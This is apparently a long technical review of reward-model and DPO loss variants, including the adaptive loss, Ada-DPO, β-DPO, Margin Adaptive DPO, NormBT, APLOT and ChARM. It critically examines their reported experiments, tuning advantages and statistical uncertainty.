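The adaptive loss replaces the logistic link function with another curve that is also the same for every pair. The new curve is ten times steeper near zero. Hong and colleagues argue that it should be steeper because a slight change in some feature can shift people's preferences faster than the logistic curve allows. However, the new curve is flat at 80% for gaps from 0.14 to 6.94. As a description of raters, this would mean that they choose the better response equally often whether the gap is 0.14 or about fifty times that.

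This curve increases the distortion from unequal noise. In the earlier two-prompt example, A was better by the same amount on both prompts, but unequal noise led to Bradley-Terry gaps of 2 and 0.5. With the settings above, the adaptive loss gives gaps of 10 and 0.05, so their ratio rises from 4 to 200 when it should be 1. At β = 1, the optimal policy would write A almost always on the first prompt and 51% of the time on the second, when it should write A 73% of the time on both. The loss would also widen the gap for a corrected typo that nearly everyone notices.

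The loss gives noisier pairs a smaller multiplier, but a correction for noise would give them a larger one, because the difference in value is the noise scale s times the log-odds of the choice. Hong and colleagues recognize that τ varies in the opposite direction to the temperature used in calibration. Calibration divides a classifier's scores by a larger number when the classifier is likely to be wrong, to make its predictions less confident. Their loss uses a larger τ for clearer preferences, which permits a larger gap. For this reason, they say that τ isn't a temperature, and they don't treat σ(Δ / τ) as a calibrated probability.

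The loss can still be useful. A developer may want the policy to move a lot where people clearly agree and hardly at all where they don't, and the adaptive curve does that more sharply than the logistic one. The adaptive curve may also suit neural networks better, since the Bradley-Terry loss nearly stops widening a gap once it exceeds 3 or so. Both are reasons to prefer a different fixed curve, and they have to be tested by experiment.

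### Ada-DPO

The same loss can replace the logistic loss in DPO. If h is the gap in log ratios between the chosen and the rejected response, as in IPO, the Ada-DPO loss is

loss = −τ log σ(h / τ) + ρτ.

The coefficient β has disappeared because it only rescales τ. Ordinary DPO corresponds to a fixed τ of 1 / β, so Ada-DPO in effect varies β with the size of the gap. (The similarly named *AdaDPO* (2026) is a separate method that balances gradient updates.)

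In their summarisation experiment, Hong and colleagues got the best results with ρ0 = 0.1, τ0 = 0.1 and τmax = 4. By Proposition 3.1, the scale then switches between its bounds at a choice rate of about 72%. Above that rate, the target gap is the same as for DPO with β = 0.25, and below it, the same as for DPO with β = 10, which barely changes the policy.

Near-certain preferences remain a problem. If every label for a pair favours A, the Ada-DPO loss keeps falling as h grows, just like the DPO loss, and its gradient shrinks much more slowly than DPO's. IPO, by contrast, has a finite target for h.

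### Experiments with simulated robots

Hong and colleagues first tested the loss on three tasks in the physics simulator PyBullet, in which a policy learns to move a simulated body called HalfCheetah, Ant or Hopper. The policy acts, a computer labels pairs of its actions, the reward model learns from those labels, and PPO trains the policy on the learned reward. This cycle repeats for 3 million time steps, with 10 random seeds. They measured success by the return, the total true reward the policy earns in an episode.

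A computer generated the preference labels, without human participants, by selecting whichever action had the higher true reward in its situation. The reward models were small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units.

The paper reports results for two ways of choosing each method's settings. One is to choose the settings that gave the highest return. The other is to choose the settings whose reward model had the highest preference accuracy, and report the return of the policy trained with that reward model.

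| Task and loss | Return, chosen by return | Accuracy | Return, chosen by accuracy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, Bradley-Terry | 2724.42 | 89.09% | 2620.83 | 89.41% |
| HalfCheetah, adaptive | 2875.45 | 89.46% | 2865.07 | 90.75% |
| Ant, Bradley-Terry | 2917.81 | 85.57% | 2750.99 | 87.93% |
| Ant, adaptive | 3177.11 | 85.48% | 3008.69 | 89.23% |
| Hopper, Bradley-Terry | 1324.91 | 92.08% | 744.66 | 93.18% |
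| Hopper, adaptive | 1692.10 | 91.36% | 1134.73 | 93.26% |

The adaptive loss produced higher returns every time. Judged by best return, the gain was 6% to 9% on HalfCheetah and Ant and 28% on Hopper. The adaptive policies also had higher returns at nearly every point in training and at every percentile of the seeds ranked by return. When each comparison covered 25 time steps instead of one, the gains fell to about 4% on HalfCheetah and Ant and 16% on Hopper.

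Some of the advantage under the first rule could come from tuning. For the adaptive loss, Hong and colleagues tried two values of τmax and three of ρ0 on top of the settings they tried for both methods. If they searched every combination, the adaptive loss had six times as many chances to produce a high return. This matters less when reward models are selected by accuracy, because return then plays no part in the selection, and the gains were still 9%, 9% and 52%. Hopper is also the cleanest comparison because, under each rule, its two reward models had the same learning rate and number of training epochs, so they differed mainly in the loss.

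The experiments are therefore fairly good evidence that the reshaped loss can help a policy. They are much weaker evidence for the explanation based on ambiguous preferences, because these labels aren't ambiguous. The computer always picks the higher reward, even when the difference is tiny, so p is always 0 or 1. Under Proposition 3.1, every pair should then get τmax. On Ant, only about 60% of the scaling factors were at τmax, and about 10% were at the lower bound. Those below τmax were lower because the reward model's gaps were small.

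Hong and colleagues also sorted the Ant pairs into five groups by true reward difference, and found that the average τ was higher in groups with larger differences. They interpret this as the method adapting to the strength of preferences. But τ depends only on the learned gap, so the result means that learned gaps tend to be larger where true gaps are larger. This is also true of ordinary reward models. In simulations for *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) found that Bradley-Terry gaps were clearly correlated with true differences in value. They attribute this partly to the smoothness of neural networks, which give similar rewards to similar items.

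The best τmax was 1 on Ant, and also on Hopper when settings were chosen by return. At that value, the adaptive loss never pushes a correctly ordered pair harder than the Bradley-Terry loss does, so it can shrink small gaps but cannot enlarge big ones. Yet the paper reports that on Ant the adaptive model learned larger gaps than the baseline for strong preferences. If that comparison used the chosen settings, something other than the adaptive loss must have caused the difference. The learning rates differed, and under one of the two selection rules the adaptive model trained for five epochs and the baseline for one.

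The returns may be better because rewards add up over an episode. A policy may have to take several slightly worse steps to reach a much better one, and a reward model that overstates small differences will get that trade-off wrong. Shrinking small gaps relative to large ones could then help even without label noise, though the paper doesn't test this explanation.

### When the most accurate reward model gives a worse policy

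In every row of the table, picking the reward model by accuracy led to a lower return than picking it by return. Some drop is expected, because no other rule can beat picking by return, but the drop on Hopper is large. There, the policy trained on a Bradley-Terry reward model with 93.18% accuracy earned little more than half the return of the policy trained on a model with 92.08% accuracy.

This mismatch is a practical problem because preference accuracy is easy to measure on held-out pairs, while measuring a policy's quality requires training the policy first. If accuracy can't identify a good reward model, a developer has to train and evaluate a policy for each candidate. Hong and colleagues argue that the adaptive loss makes accuracy a more reliable way to choose a reward model. The table shows how much return each method lost when the reward model was chosen by accuracy.

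| Task | Bradley-Terry, single steps | Adaptive, single steps | Bradley-Terry, 25 steps | Adaptive, 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 3.0% |
| Ant | 5.7% | 5.3% | 3.3% | 1.5% |
| Hopper | 43.8% | 32.9% | 9.8% | 0% |

The adaptive loss did better in five of the six comparisons, all except HalfCheetah with 25 steps, though the difference on Ant with single steps was negligible. Even with the adaptive loss, a developer who relied on accuracy would have lost a third of the return on Hopper. The loss seems to reduce the problem somewhat, but six comparisons on three tasks are too few to conclude much more.

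Other researchers have seen the same mismatch in language models. Razin and colleagues, who attribute it to reward variance, cite three earlier studies in which more accurate reward models did not always lead to stronger language models. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, 2025) trained two versions of DPO that sampled the training comparisons differently. One reached 80% preference accuracy and the other 71%. When a larger reward model compared their answers with those of ordinary DPO, the more accurate version won 57.8% of the time and the less accurate one 62.4%.

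Chittepu and colleagues also looked at which pairs each version got right. The more accurate version did better on pairs with small differences in quality and worse on pairs with large ones. Preference accuracy counts both kinds equally, and small differences are common, so a model can gain accuracy while getting worse at the distinctions that matter most. A loss that pushes the model less on pairs with small differences might avoid some of this problem.

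Accuracy is still useful in some settings despite this mismatch. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared reward models' scores on an accuracy benchmark with their performance in best-of-n sampling and RLHF. The scores strongly predicted the results of best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the rewards. RLHF results also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family.

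### Experiments with language models

Hong and colleagues tested Ada-DPO with Llama-2 7B on summarising Reddit posts and writing single replies in a dialogue, this time with preference labels from people. For summaries they used the comparisons OpenAI collected for its 2020 summarisation project, and for dialogue the 170,000 comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They fine-tuned the model on each task, then trained it with Ada-DPO, DPO, IPO or SLiC-HF, a method whose loss stops widening the gap once it reaches a fixed margin.

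A language model then compared each trained policy's answers with those of the fine-tuned starting model. The published paper names Claude 3 as this judge, while the preprint by Hong and colleagues names Claude 2. The judge compared each pair of answers in both orders, and an answer won only if the judge chose it both times.

Ada-DPO had the highest win rate on both tasks, with preference accuracy similar to the other methods. When the researchers chose settings by accuracy instead, Ada-DPO again beat DPO. The paper shows these win rates only in bar charts, but it gives exact figures for the quadratic variant on dialogue. That variant won on 448 of the 800 test prompts (56.00%), against 427 (53.38%) for DPO. Each percentage has a sampling error of about 3.5 points either way, so the difference could easily be chance.

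All the language results come from a single training run per setting, and Ada-DPO was again tuned over more combinations of settings than DPO. On summaries, the search for DPO covered 16 combinations, from four learning rates and four values of β. The search for Ada-DPO covered 64, from the same learning rates, four values of ρ0 and four of τmax. Hong and colleagues call ρ the most important of the three extra settings and report that smaller values often worked better. Their chart of summarisation win rates for different values of ρ has an axis running from 20% to 50%, which suggests that a bad choice of ρ can lower the win rate by more than the method raises it.

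On dialogue, the implicit rewards were surprisingly poor at predicting which reply a person had preferred. Their accuracy was 54.39% for DPO and 53.56% for the quadratic variant, when guessing would give 50%. Both policies still beat their starting model more often than not. This is another case of the mismatch between accuracy and quality, or possibly a sign that these runs learned little from the preference labels.

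### The learned scales on real text

For summaries, about 40% of the scaling factors were at the upper bound and the rest were spread over the range. The dataset also records each rater's confidence from 1 to 4, which the training didn't use. The average τ rose with this confidence score. This is more interesting than the result on Ant, because the scores came from people. But the averages for the four scores seem to lie between about 3.0 and 3.6, while τ can range from 0.1 to 4, so τ is a poor guide to how confident a rater was on any one pair. Since τ is a function of the gap, the gaps learned by ordinary DPO might follow the confidence scores just as well. A fair test would check this too, but the paper doesn't report it.

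Hong and colleagues give two examples of what the policies learned. In one, the rejected summary breaks down into repetitions of the word "obnoxiously", while the chosen one makes sense. In the other, about a man whose bipolar disorder worries his girlfriend, the two summaries are nearly the same.

| Pair | τ | Gap under DPO | Gap under Ada-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible summary against gibberish | 4.0 | 1.13 | 30.4 |
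| Two similar summaries | 0.1 | 0.385 | 0.031 |

The two methods' gaps may not be in the same units, because DPO's implicit reward includes β and Ada-DPO has absorbed it. Ratios within each method avoid this problem. The first pair's gap is 3 times the second's under DPO and nearly 1,000 times the second's under Ada-DPO.

A much larger gap for gibberish seems right, though it is unclear whether the policy benefits from a gap of 30. If the gap is a difference in log ratios, as the Ada-DPO formula suggests, training has changed the relative odds of the two summaries by a factor of more than ten trillion. A far smaller change would have made the gibberish very unlikely.

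### Later work

No independent group seems to have replicated these results. Kaufmann and colleagues discuss the adaptive loss in an appendix but didn't include it in their experiments. Chittepu and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison of DPO variants either. Hong and colleagues had not released their code when their paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, though they said they would.

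The age of the experiments also limits what we can conclude from them about current systems. Llama-2 7B dates from 2023 and is far weaker than today's models, and the researchers trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA) during preference training. A stronger model might separate easy pairs quickly under any loss, in which case widening those gaps further could do more harm than good. It might equally benefit from spending less effort on near-ties. The published results don't show which is more likely.

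Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the adaptive loss suits data with no reliable measure of preference strength, while their own method needs such a measure. They describe the adaptation as implicit, much like the way ordinary Bradley-Terry training picks up differences in strength. They also propose a test that takes pairs of items with known true values and calculates the correlation between the sizes of the true and learned gaps, ignoring whether the order is right. Running this test on both losses, using data where the noise differs between pairs, would show directly whether reshaping the loss brings rewards closer to real differences in value or only spreads them out.

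## Weights and margins computed from the model's own scores

In Ada-DPO, a pair's reward gap sets its scale, and wide gaps can keep growing. Several other methods also compute a pair's influence from the model's own scores, but many of them reduce the influence of clear pairs and concentrate on close ones. Both approaches have outperformed ordinary DPO in published experiments, which is some evidence that neither is wrong.

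### β-DPO

Wu and colleagues based β-DPO on their finding that a low β suits pairs of replies similar in quality and a high β suits pairs that differ widely in quality. Their low-gap pairs came from HH-RLHF. For the high-gap pairs, they kept the chosen reply and replaced the rejected one with a reply from a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B. They trained Pythia models of three sizes on each dataset and on an even mixture of the two, then used GPT-4 to compare the models' replies with the dataset's chosen replies.

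Nobody judged the new pairs, so the larger difference in quality is an assumption. The high-gap pairs also differ in which model wrote the rejected reply. A policy can lower the loss on them by learning to avoid Pythia's style, whether or not that style is worse. This might be why a larger β worked better there.

The simplest version of the method gives each pair its own coefficient:

β for the pair = β0 × (1 + a × (Δ − M0)).

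Here Δ is the pair's implicit reward gap, computed with a benchmark coefficient β0 (usually 0.1). M0 is a threshold, and *a* sets the strength of the adjustment. Wu and colleagues prefer a batch rule, which replaces Δ with the average gap in the training batch and applies the resulting β to every pair in that batch. M0 is a moving average of these batch gaps, and each update sets it to 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the new average.

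Before computing β, the method filters out unusual pairs. It weights each pair by where its gap falls on a bell curve centred on M0, with the standard deviation of recent gaps, and uses these weights to draw 80% of the batch without replacement. Wu and colleagues think the model has little left to learn from a pair with a very large positive gap, and that a pair with a very negative gap may be mislabelled.

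The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's reply on HH-RLHF.

| Method | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.2% | 42.8% | 51.5% |
| Batch rule without the filter | 27.2% | 43.5% | 55.2% |
| Batch rule with the filter | 30.2% | 48.7% | 57.1% |

The batch rule alone added only about one percentage point for the two smaller models. The full method raised Llama-3 8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, from 40.4% to 43.4%.

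The batch rule probably doesn't make the adjustment that the low-gap and high-gap experiment supports, because a shuffled batch contains both clear and close pairs and they all get the same β. The average gap also varies little from batch to batch. If gaps had a standard deviation of 2, the average of the 51 pairs left from a batch of 64 would have a standard deviation of about 0.3. With *a* at 0.6, β would usually stay within 20% of its benchmark.

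### Why Wu and colleagues avoid a separate β for each pair

In a further experiment, Wu and colleagues mixed high-gap pairs into the low-gap data and compared the two rules.

| Method | Win rate, 10% high-gap pairs | Win rate, 40% high-gap pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.2% | 29.2% |
| Separate β for each pair | 49.2% | 16.8% |
| One β for each batch | 57.7% | 34.9% |

They explain that using a separate β for each pair magnifies outliers. A pair with an extreme gap gets an extreme β and then a disproportionate update, which widens the spread of gaps further. Averaging over a batch dampens this effect. The per-pair rule also did worse when they took the gaps from external reward models. With ArmoRM's scores and SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, the AlpacaEval 2 score was 53.7% without adjustment, 49.1% with the per-pair rule and 54.9% with the batch rule.

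The formula suggests another cause of the collapse. With *a* at 0.6 and M0 at 1, β reaches zero when a pair's gap is −0.67 and is negative below that. When β is negative, the DPO loss falls as the policy moves towards the rejected response, so training would favour the rejected response on the pairs that the model already misorders most. Rho (2025) points out in *Margin Adaptive DPO* that even the batch rule can produce a negative β. Single pairs fall far below the average much more often than whole batches do, so negative values could account for much of the collapse, unless the software sets a floor on β.

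The failure may therefore be specific to this rule. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also gives each pair its own β, but chooses it by checking whether the log ratio between the chosen and rejected responses rises or falls steadily when β changes slightly. It uses no batch statistics and reports better results than existing methods on general chatbot benchmarks.

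### Margin Adaptive DPO

Rho's method leaves β alone and changes the weight of each pair. It first trains an ordinary reward model on the preference data. Let g be that model's reward for the chosen response minus its reward for the rejected one, and let T be a threshold above which a pair counts as clear. A coefficient c falls smoothly from a maximum above 1, when g is near zero, to a minimum below 1, when g is large in either direction, and equals 1 at T. The weight is

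- σ(c × g) / σ(g), if g is greater than −T;
- 1, if g is −T or less.

The method multiplies each pair's DPO loss by this weight. The second case is for stability, because the ratio would otherwise grow without limit for pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order by a large gap. In a stress test, Rho flipped the labels of 30% of the training pairs, all with reward gaps above T. Without the second case, the gradients grew by orders of magnitude, and with it they stayed close to those of ordinary DPO.

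If many raters judge a close pair and the reward model predicts their choices correctly, the weights train the policy toward an implicit gap of c × g instead of g. With c at 4, a gap of 0.5 becomes a target of 2.

The restraint on clear pairs is much milder than this amplification. Labels that agree with the reward model keep at least half their weight, and labels that strongly disagree keep all of it. At worst, this reduction in weight halves the odds the policy aims for, which lowers the target gap by log 2, or about 0.7. A gap of 7 would still have a target of at least 6.3.

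Rho tested the method on 97,712 of OpenAI's summary comparisons with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Gemini 3 Flash compared summaries of 1,000 held-out posts in both orders, and a win counted only if both verdicts agreed. The table gives the share of wins minus the share of losses, over five sampling temperatures.

| Comparison | Net win rate |
|---|---|
| Margin Adaptive DPO against IPO | 65 to 68 points |
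| Margin Adaptive DPO against DPO | 31 to 35 points |
| Margin Adaptive DPO against β-DPO | 2 to 11 points |
| Amplification of close pairs only, against the untrained model | 80 to 83 points |
| Restraint of clear pairs only, against the untrained model | 48 to 52 points |
| DPO against the untrained model | 42 to 45 points |

Nearly all of the improvement came from amplifying close pairs. Adding the restraint made a difference only when the model always picked its most likely next word, where the full method led by 5.2 points. With 1,000 prompts, sampling error can reach about 6 points either way, so that lead and the smallest lead over β-DPO could be due to chance. Rho also notes that the evidence covers one model family and one task.

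### One clear pair and one close pair

The next table shows how hard each loss pushes to widen the implicit reward gap for two correctly ordered pairs, a close one with a gap of 0.2 and a clear one with a gap of 3. Ada-DPO uses the earlier settings for the adaptive loss (ρ = −0.5, τ between 0.1 and 5). β-DPO uses the per-pair rule with *a* = 0.6 and M0 = 1. For Margin Adaptive DPO, the reward model is assumed to give the same two gaps, T is 1.5, and c runs from 4 down to 0.

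| Loss | Push on the close pair | Push on the clear pair | Clear divided by close |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.45 | 0.047 | 0.11 |
| Ada-DPO | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| β-DPO, separate β | 0.25 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| Margin Adaptive DPO | 0.54 | 0.027 | 0.05 |

Hong and colleagues' method pushes the clear pair about four times as hard as DPO does, Rho's a little over half as hard, and the per-pair version of β-DPO about a sixteenth as hard. Under the batch rule, both pairs would get the same push as in DPO if the batch's average gap equaled M0.

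In the first column of the β-DPO row, the push falls from 0.45 to 0.25, even though Wu and colleagues lower β on close pairs to make their updates more assertive. Lowering β has two opposite effects. The slope of the DPO loss with respect to the log-ratio gap h is β/2 at the start of training, so a lower β begins with a weaker push. But the push also fades more slowly, and the gap at which it balances opposing labels is the log-odds divided by β, so a lower β eventually moves the policy further. The early effect could matter more in a short training run. These opposite effects may be why papers describe β in contradictory ways. *SP^2DPO* (2026) associates larger values with stronger updates, while Wu and colleagues associate them with caution.

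### What a large gap means

Hong and colleagues interpret a large gap as a strong preference, which the reward should reflect. Wu and colleagues and Rho interpret it as a sign of an easy example that the policy has already learned and could overfit. Both can be true of the same pair, since a reply with instructions for making a poison may be far worse than a refusal and also very easy to distinguish from it. Hong and colleagues' interpretation concerns how far apart the two rewards should end up, while the other concerns where further training is useful.

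Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, compare the gap that an external reward model assigns to a pair with the implicit gap that the policy has reached so far, and select the pairs where the policy still has furthest to go. This gives priority to strong preferences that the policy hasn't learned yet. They report that this method improves alignment more than selecting by either gap alone, across several base models and training objectives.

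The two camps may also disagree less than their descriptions suggest, because they call a preference "clear" at different gaps. Rho's stress test used a threshold of 7, which corresponds to 99.9% agreement under the Bradley-Terry model. If the main experiments used a similar threshold, they treated a pair with a gap of 3 as close and amplified its target, much as Ada-DPO would.

To settle the question, researchers would have to fix each pair's β before training, using information from outside the model. They could start with pairs that have many independent labels and a separate rating of how much the difference matters. They would train one policy with a lower β on clear pairs and another with a higher β on those pairs. They would train a third with the same β values shuffled at random, to check whether it matters which pairs receive them. Human judges would then compare the policies at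 equal KL divergence, after equal amounts of tuning.

The clear pairs should include both trivial differences, such as a corrected typo, and serious ones. If the model should be allowed to change more on pairs with large gaps, the lower β should reduce serious mistakes on new prompts. If clear pairs mainly cause overfitting, the higher β should perform better, especially with little data. A gain on serious differences and a loss on trivial ones would mean that neither rule works, since both treat pairs with the same gap alike.

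### NormBT and the distance between representations

When a reward model is trained, the Bradley-Terry gradient for a pair of responses should depend on how wrong the model is about that pair. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradient also depends on how differently the network represents the two responses.

A typical reward model turns a response into a list of numbers, v(A), and computes the reward as a weighted sum of them, r(A) = u · v(A) + b. For a pair in which the rater chose A, the gradient with respect to the weights u is

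−(1 − σ(Δ)) × (v(A) − v(B)).

For the last layer, the size of the gradient is exactly the prediction error, 1 − σ(Δ), multiplied by the distance between v(A) and v(B). For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues prove only an upper bound of the same form, under a smoothness assumption. They also measured the gradients and found that, among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, the gradient grew with the distance.

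A refusal and a harmful answer have very different representations, so the pair produces a large update. Two programs that differ by one logical error have almost the same representation, so they produce a small update even if the model ranks them wrongly. On RewardBench, a benchmark that tests reward models on chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients.

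Their method, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

(running average distance) / (distance for this pair).

The running average keeps typical weights near 1 as the representations change during training. In an experiment without it, accuracy on reasoning fell from 80.7% to 65.0%.

Xie and colleagues trained two small models on 80,000 pairs from each of two datasets. The last two columns of the table below show averages over the three RewardBench categories other than reasoning.

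| Model and training data | Reasoning, Bradley-Terry | Reasoning, NormBT | Others, Bradley-Terry | Others, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4% | 80.7% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7% | 76.9% | 75.7% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 77.5% | 80.7% | 79.0% | 79.9% |
| Llama-3.2 3B, Skywork | 67.1% | 74.6% | 84.7% | 83.8% |

The evidence is fairly convincing because the gains are concentrated where the theory predicts them, and Xie and colleagues tuned the baseline's learning rate extensively. NormBT also improved results on three harder benchmarks, by 0.5 to 4.1 points on average, and led to better responses in best-of-n sampling. The experiments don't include training a policy with reinforcement learning.

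Upweighting pairs of similar responses is useful if people can tell which response is better. If the two are practically equal and the rater guessed, NormBT gives that guess extra weight. A label for a pair at a tenth of the average distance counts ten times as much as one at the average distance. Xie and colleagues argue for the method on well-curated data, where responses a small distance apart often differ decisively.

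NormBT changes how strongly a pair influences training but doesn't change the logistic curve. The moderate utility model instead divides the value difference by a distance. A loss of −log σ(Δ / distance) would remove the distance from the last layer's gradient, as NormBT does, and let noise grow with dissimilarity, as in the moderate utility model. It is an open question whether distances inside a network match the ones that matter to raters.

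### Margins from similarity and from likelihood

Another way to change a pair's influence is to subtract a margin m from its reward gap:

loss = −log σ(Δ − m).

When the loss subtracts a margin m from the gap between a pair's two scores, training pushes the scores apart as strongly as it would with no margin and a gap m smaller. Two methods from 2025 compute m from the reward model's own scores, but they assign larger margins to opposite kinds of pairs.

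Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, want larger margins for pairs that are hard to tell apart. For every chosen response i and rejected response j in a batch, they compute a cost:

cost(i, j) = γ × similarity(i, j) + (1 − γ) × (1 − σ(reward of i − reward of j)).

The similarity is the cosine similarity of the two representations, and γ worked best at about 0.5. The cost is high if the responses are alike or the model doesn't yet score the chosen one higher. An optimal-transport algorithm then matches the set of chosen responses to the set of rejected ones at the lowest total cost. It may split each response's share among several partners, and a small entropy term favors such splits. The margin for response i is the total cost of its share.

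The cost compares rewards across prompts, even though each prompt's rewards have their own arbitrary zero point. The published formulas also make the margins small. Each response's share in a batch of B pairs is 1/B and no cost exceeds 1, so no margin can exceed 1/B. In a batch of 32, that limit is about 0.03, too small to change the gradient much. A simpler variant, PointMargin, adds up the costs without the matching, which makes its margins about B² times larger. Both variants learned faster than the baselines, so either the software scales the margins differently or the benefit comes from something else.

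APLOT's reported gains are large, but much of its lead may come from a weak baseline. With Gemma 2B and 40,000 training pairs, APLOT's accuracy on held-out Unified-Feedback pairs was 73.8%, compared with 68.8% for the Bradley-Terry model and 69.6% for a fixed margin of 1. On HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, APLOT scored 81.3% and the Bradley-Terry model 70.3%. Li and colleagues took these baseline figures from an earlier paper. That paper's Bradley-Terry baseline averaged 64.5% on RewardBench, while the one that Xie and colleagues tuned themselves, with the same base model and twice as many pairs from the same collection, reached 72.3%.

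Li and colleagues also flipped 20% of the labels in a 20,000-pair training set. APLOT then averaged 76.2% on three tests, against 72.4% for the Bradley-Terry model and 75.2% for the best alternative. When they trained a policy with PPO, its average over nine benchmarks rose from 55.7 to 58.6, compared with 56.9 for an existing Skywork reward model.

Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, built reward models for chatbots that play characters. Their Act-Adaptive Margin uses the reward model's ability to generate text:

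m = log probability of the chosen response − log probability of the rejected response.

Here the margin m is large when the network already finds the chosen response more likely, and negative when it finds the rejected one more likely. Fang and colleagues treat m as confidence in the label and make the network learn more from pairs with high confidence. They add a small fine-tuning loss to preserve the network's ability to write in character.

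Because reversing the label reverses the sign of this margin, m, the best-fitting reward gap is the log-odds of the choice plus m. The reward therefore becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry reward plus the log probability of the response, so the method gives higher rewards to text that the network is likely to write. This can help when labels are scarce and the network already writes well.

With Qwen2.5-7B and fewer than 5,000 expert labels for each criterion, the margin and the fine-tuning loss together raised agreement with human labels from 56.5% to 68.6% on fidelity to a character's background, and from 55.1% to 66.4% on how engaging the character was. On characters absent from training, the Bradley-Terry models scored 50.8% and 52.0%, so almost nothing they had learned carried over. With 80,000 general-purpose pairs, the gains were smaller, from 87.4% to 90.5% on RewardBench and from 66.8%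 to 68.1% on JudgeBench. The JudgeBench score on mathematics fell from 85.7% to 75.0%.

### When the model is confident and wrong

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss makes its largest corrections on pairs where the model's scores most strongly contradict the label. Methods that use the model's own scores can weaken these corrections. The β-DPO filter tends to drop such pairs, and Act-Adaptive Margin can give them a negative margin, which shrinks the correction. Either the model or the label may be wrong in these cases, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

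The effect is strongest in Margin Adaptive DPO. The table gives its weights with T at 7 and the largest c at 4, as in Rho's stress test. The smallest c of 0 and the transition rate of 1 are illustrative.

| Size of the reward model's gap | Weight if the rater agrees | Weight if the rater disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 1.01 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 1 |

A label that contradicts a gap of 2 gets almost no weight, while one that contradicts a gap of 10 gets full weight. The amplification that produced most of Rho's gains therefore consists largely of ignoring raters who disagree with the reward model. This helps if those raters' labels are mistakes. But if the reward model has learned a bias, such as scoring long summaries too highly, the policy will learn it too, and the labels will do less to correct it.

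The reward model also scores the same pairs it was trained on, so the gaps between its scores partly reflect memorised labels. At least 30% of the gaps were above 7, which under the Bradley-Terry model implies that more than 99.9% of raters would agree, and human raters rarely agree that often. Rho proves that small errors in the reward model's parameters change the loss only slightly, but the proof assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and doesn't cover systematic bias. A precaution would be to split the data and score each part with a reward model trained on the rest.

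NormBT is less exposed to this problem because its weight doesn't depend on which response the model prefers. A confident mistake therefore still produces a large update. APLOT has the opposite weakness. It is designed to give larger margins to pairs the model scores in the wrong order, so a mislabelled pair may get extra weight.

Fang and colleagues tested a more direct form of circularity by letting a reward model choose its own training data. The model scored unlabelled pairs, and those whose score gap plus margin was high enough went into the training set for the next round. Starting from 2,250 labelled pairs, average accuracy rose from 58.8% to 62.1% in four rounds. Starting from 4,800, it rose from 61.3% to 63.1% after two rounds and then fell back to 61.3%. Fang and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to noisy data, though changes of this size could also be chance.

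Checking one model's scores against another's helps only if the two make different mistakes. *Less is More* (2025) found that implicit gaps from Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters agreed closely with each other but only weakly with an external reward model. It therefore gives low priority to any pair with a small gap from even one source, which discards many of the close pairs that Rho amplifies.

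Some methods take the weights from outside the policy. *SP^2DPO* has a language model analyse each pair and fixes its β before training. *When Scores Conflict with Preferences* (Liu and Yan, 2026) reduces the weight of pairs whose chosen response does worse on a separate criterion, such as correctness or length. Such criteria can often conflict with the raters' choices. In the pairs that Liu and Yan built from model answers to grade-school maths problems, the preferred answer was the incorrect one 71% of the time. In HelpSteer2, the preferred response was the longer one in 57% of pairs, and giving those pairs less weight because of length overrides the raters even when they wanted the extra detail.

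## Asking people how strong their preference is

Developers can ask raters how clear a preference is instead of inferring it from a model's scores. Meta did this for its Llama 2 chat models. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose the better of two responses, and rated it significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (*Llama 2*, 2023). The last grade also covered "unsure". Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons.

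NVIDIA's annotators used three grades in each direction, from "slightly better" to "much better". In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) left out a tie option so that annotators would look harder for small differences. Three to five people rated each pair. NVIDIA kept the three ratings closest to one another, averaged them and rounded the result, so a pair could still end up as a tie.

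The grades contain information that the choices alone do not. The next table shows how often Llama 2's reward models matched the annotator's choice on new pairs.

| Annotator's rating | Safety model, safety pairs | Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |

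Annotators also agreed with one another more often on pairs with a large difference.

### Three ways to put a rating into the loss

Suppose a rater chose A and called it much better than B, and let Δ be A's reward minus B's. Developers have changed the Bradley-Terry loss in three ways to use this rating:

- Llama 2's margin loss is −log σ(Δ − m), with a larger m for stronger ratings.
- HelpSteer2's scaled loss is −w log σ(Δ), where the weight w is 1, 2 or 3.
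- The soft-label loss is −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ), where p is closer to 1 for stronger ratings.

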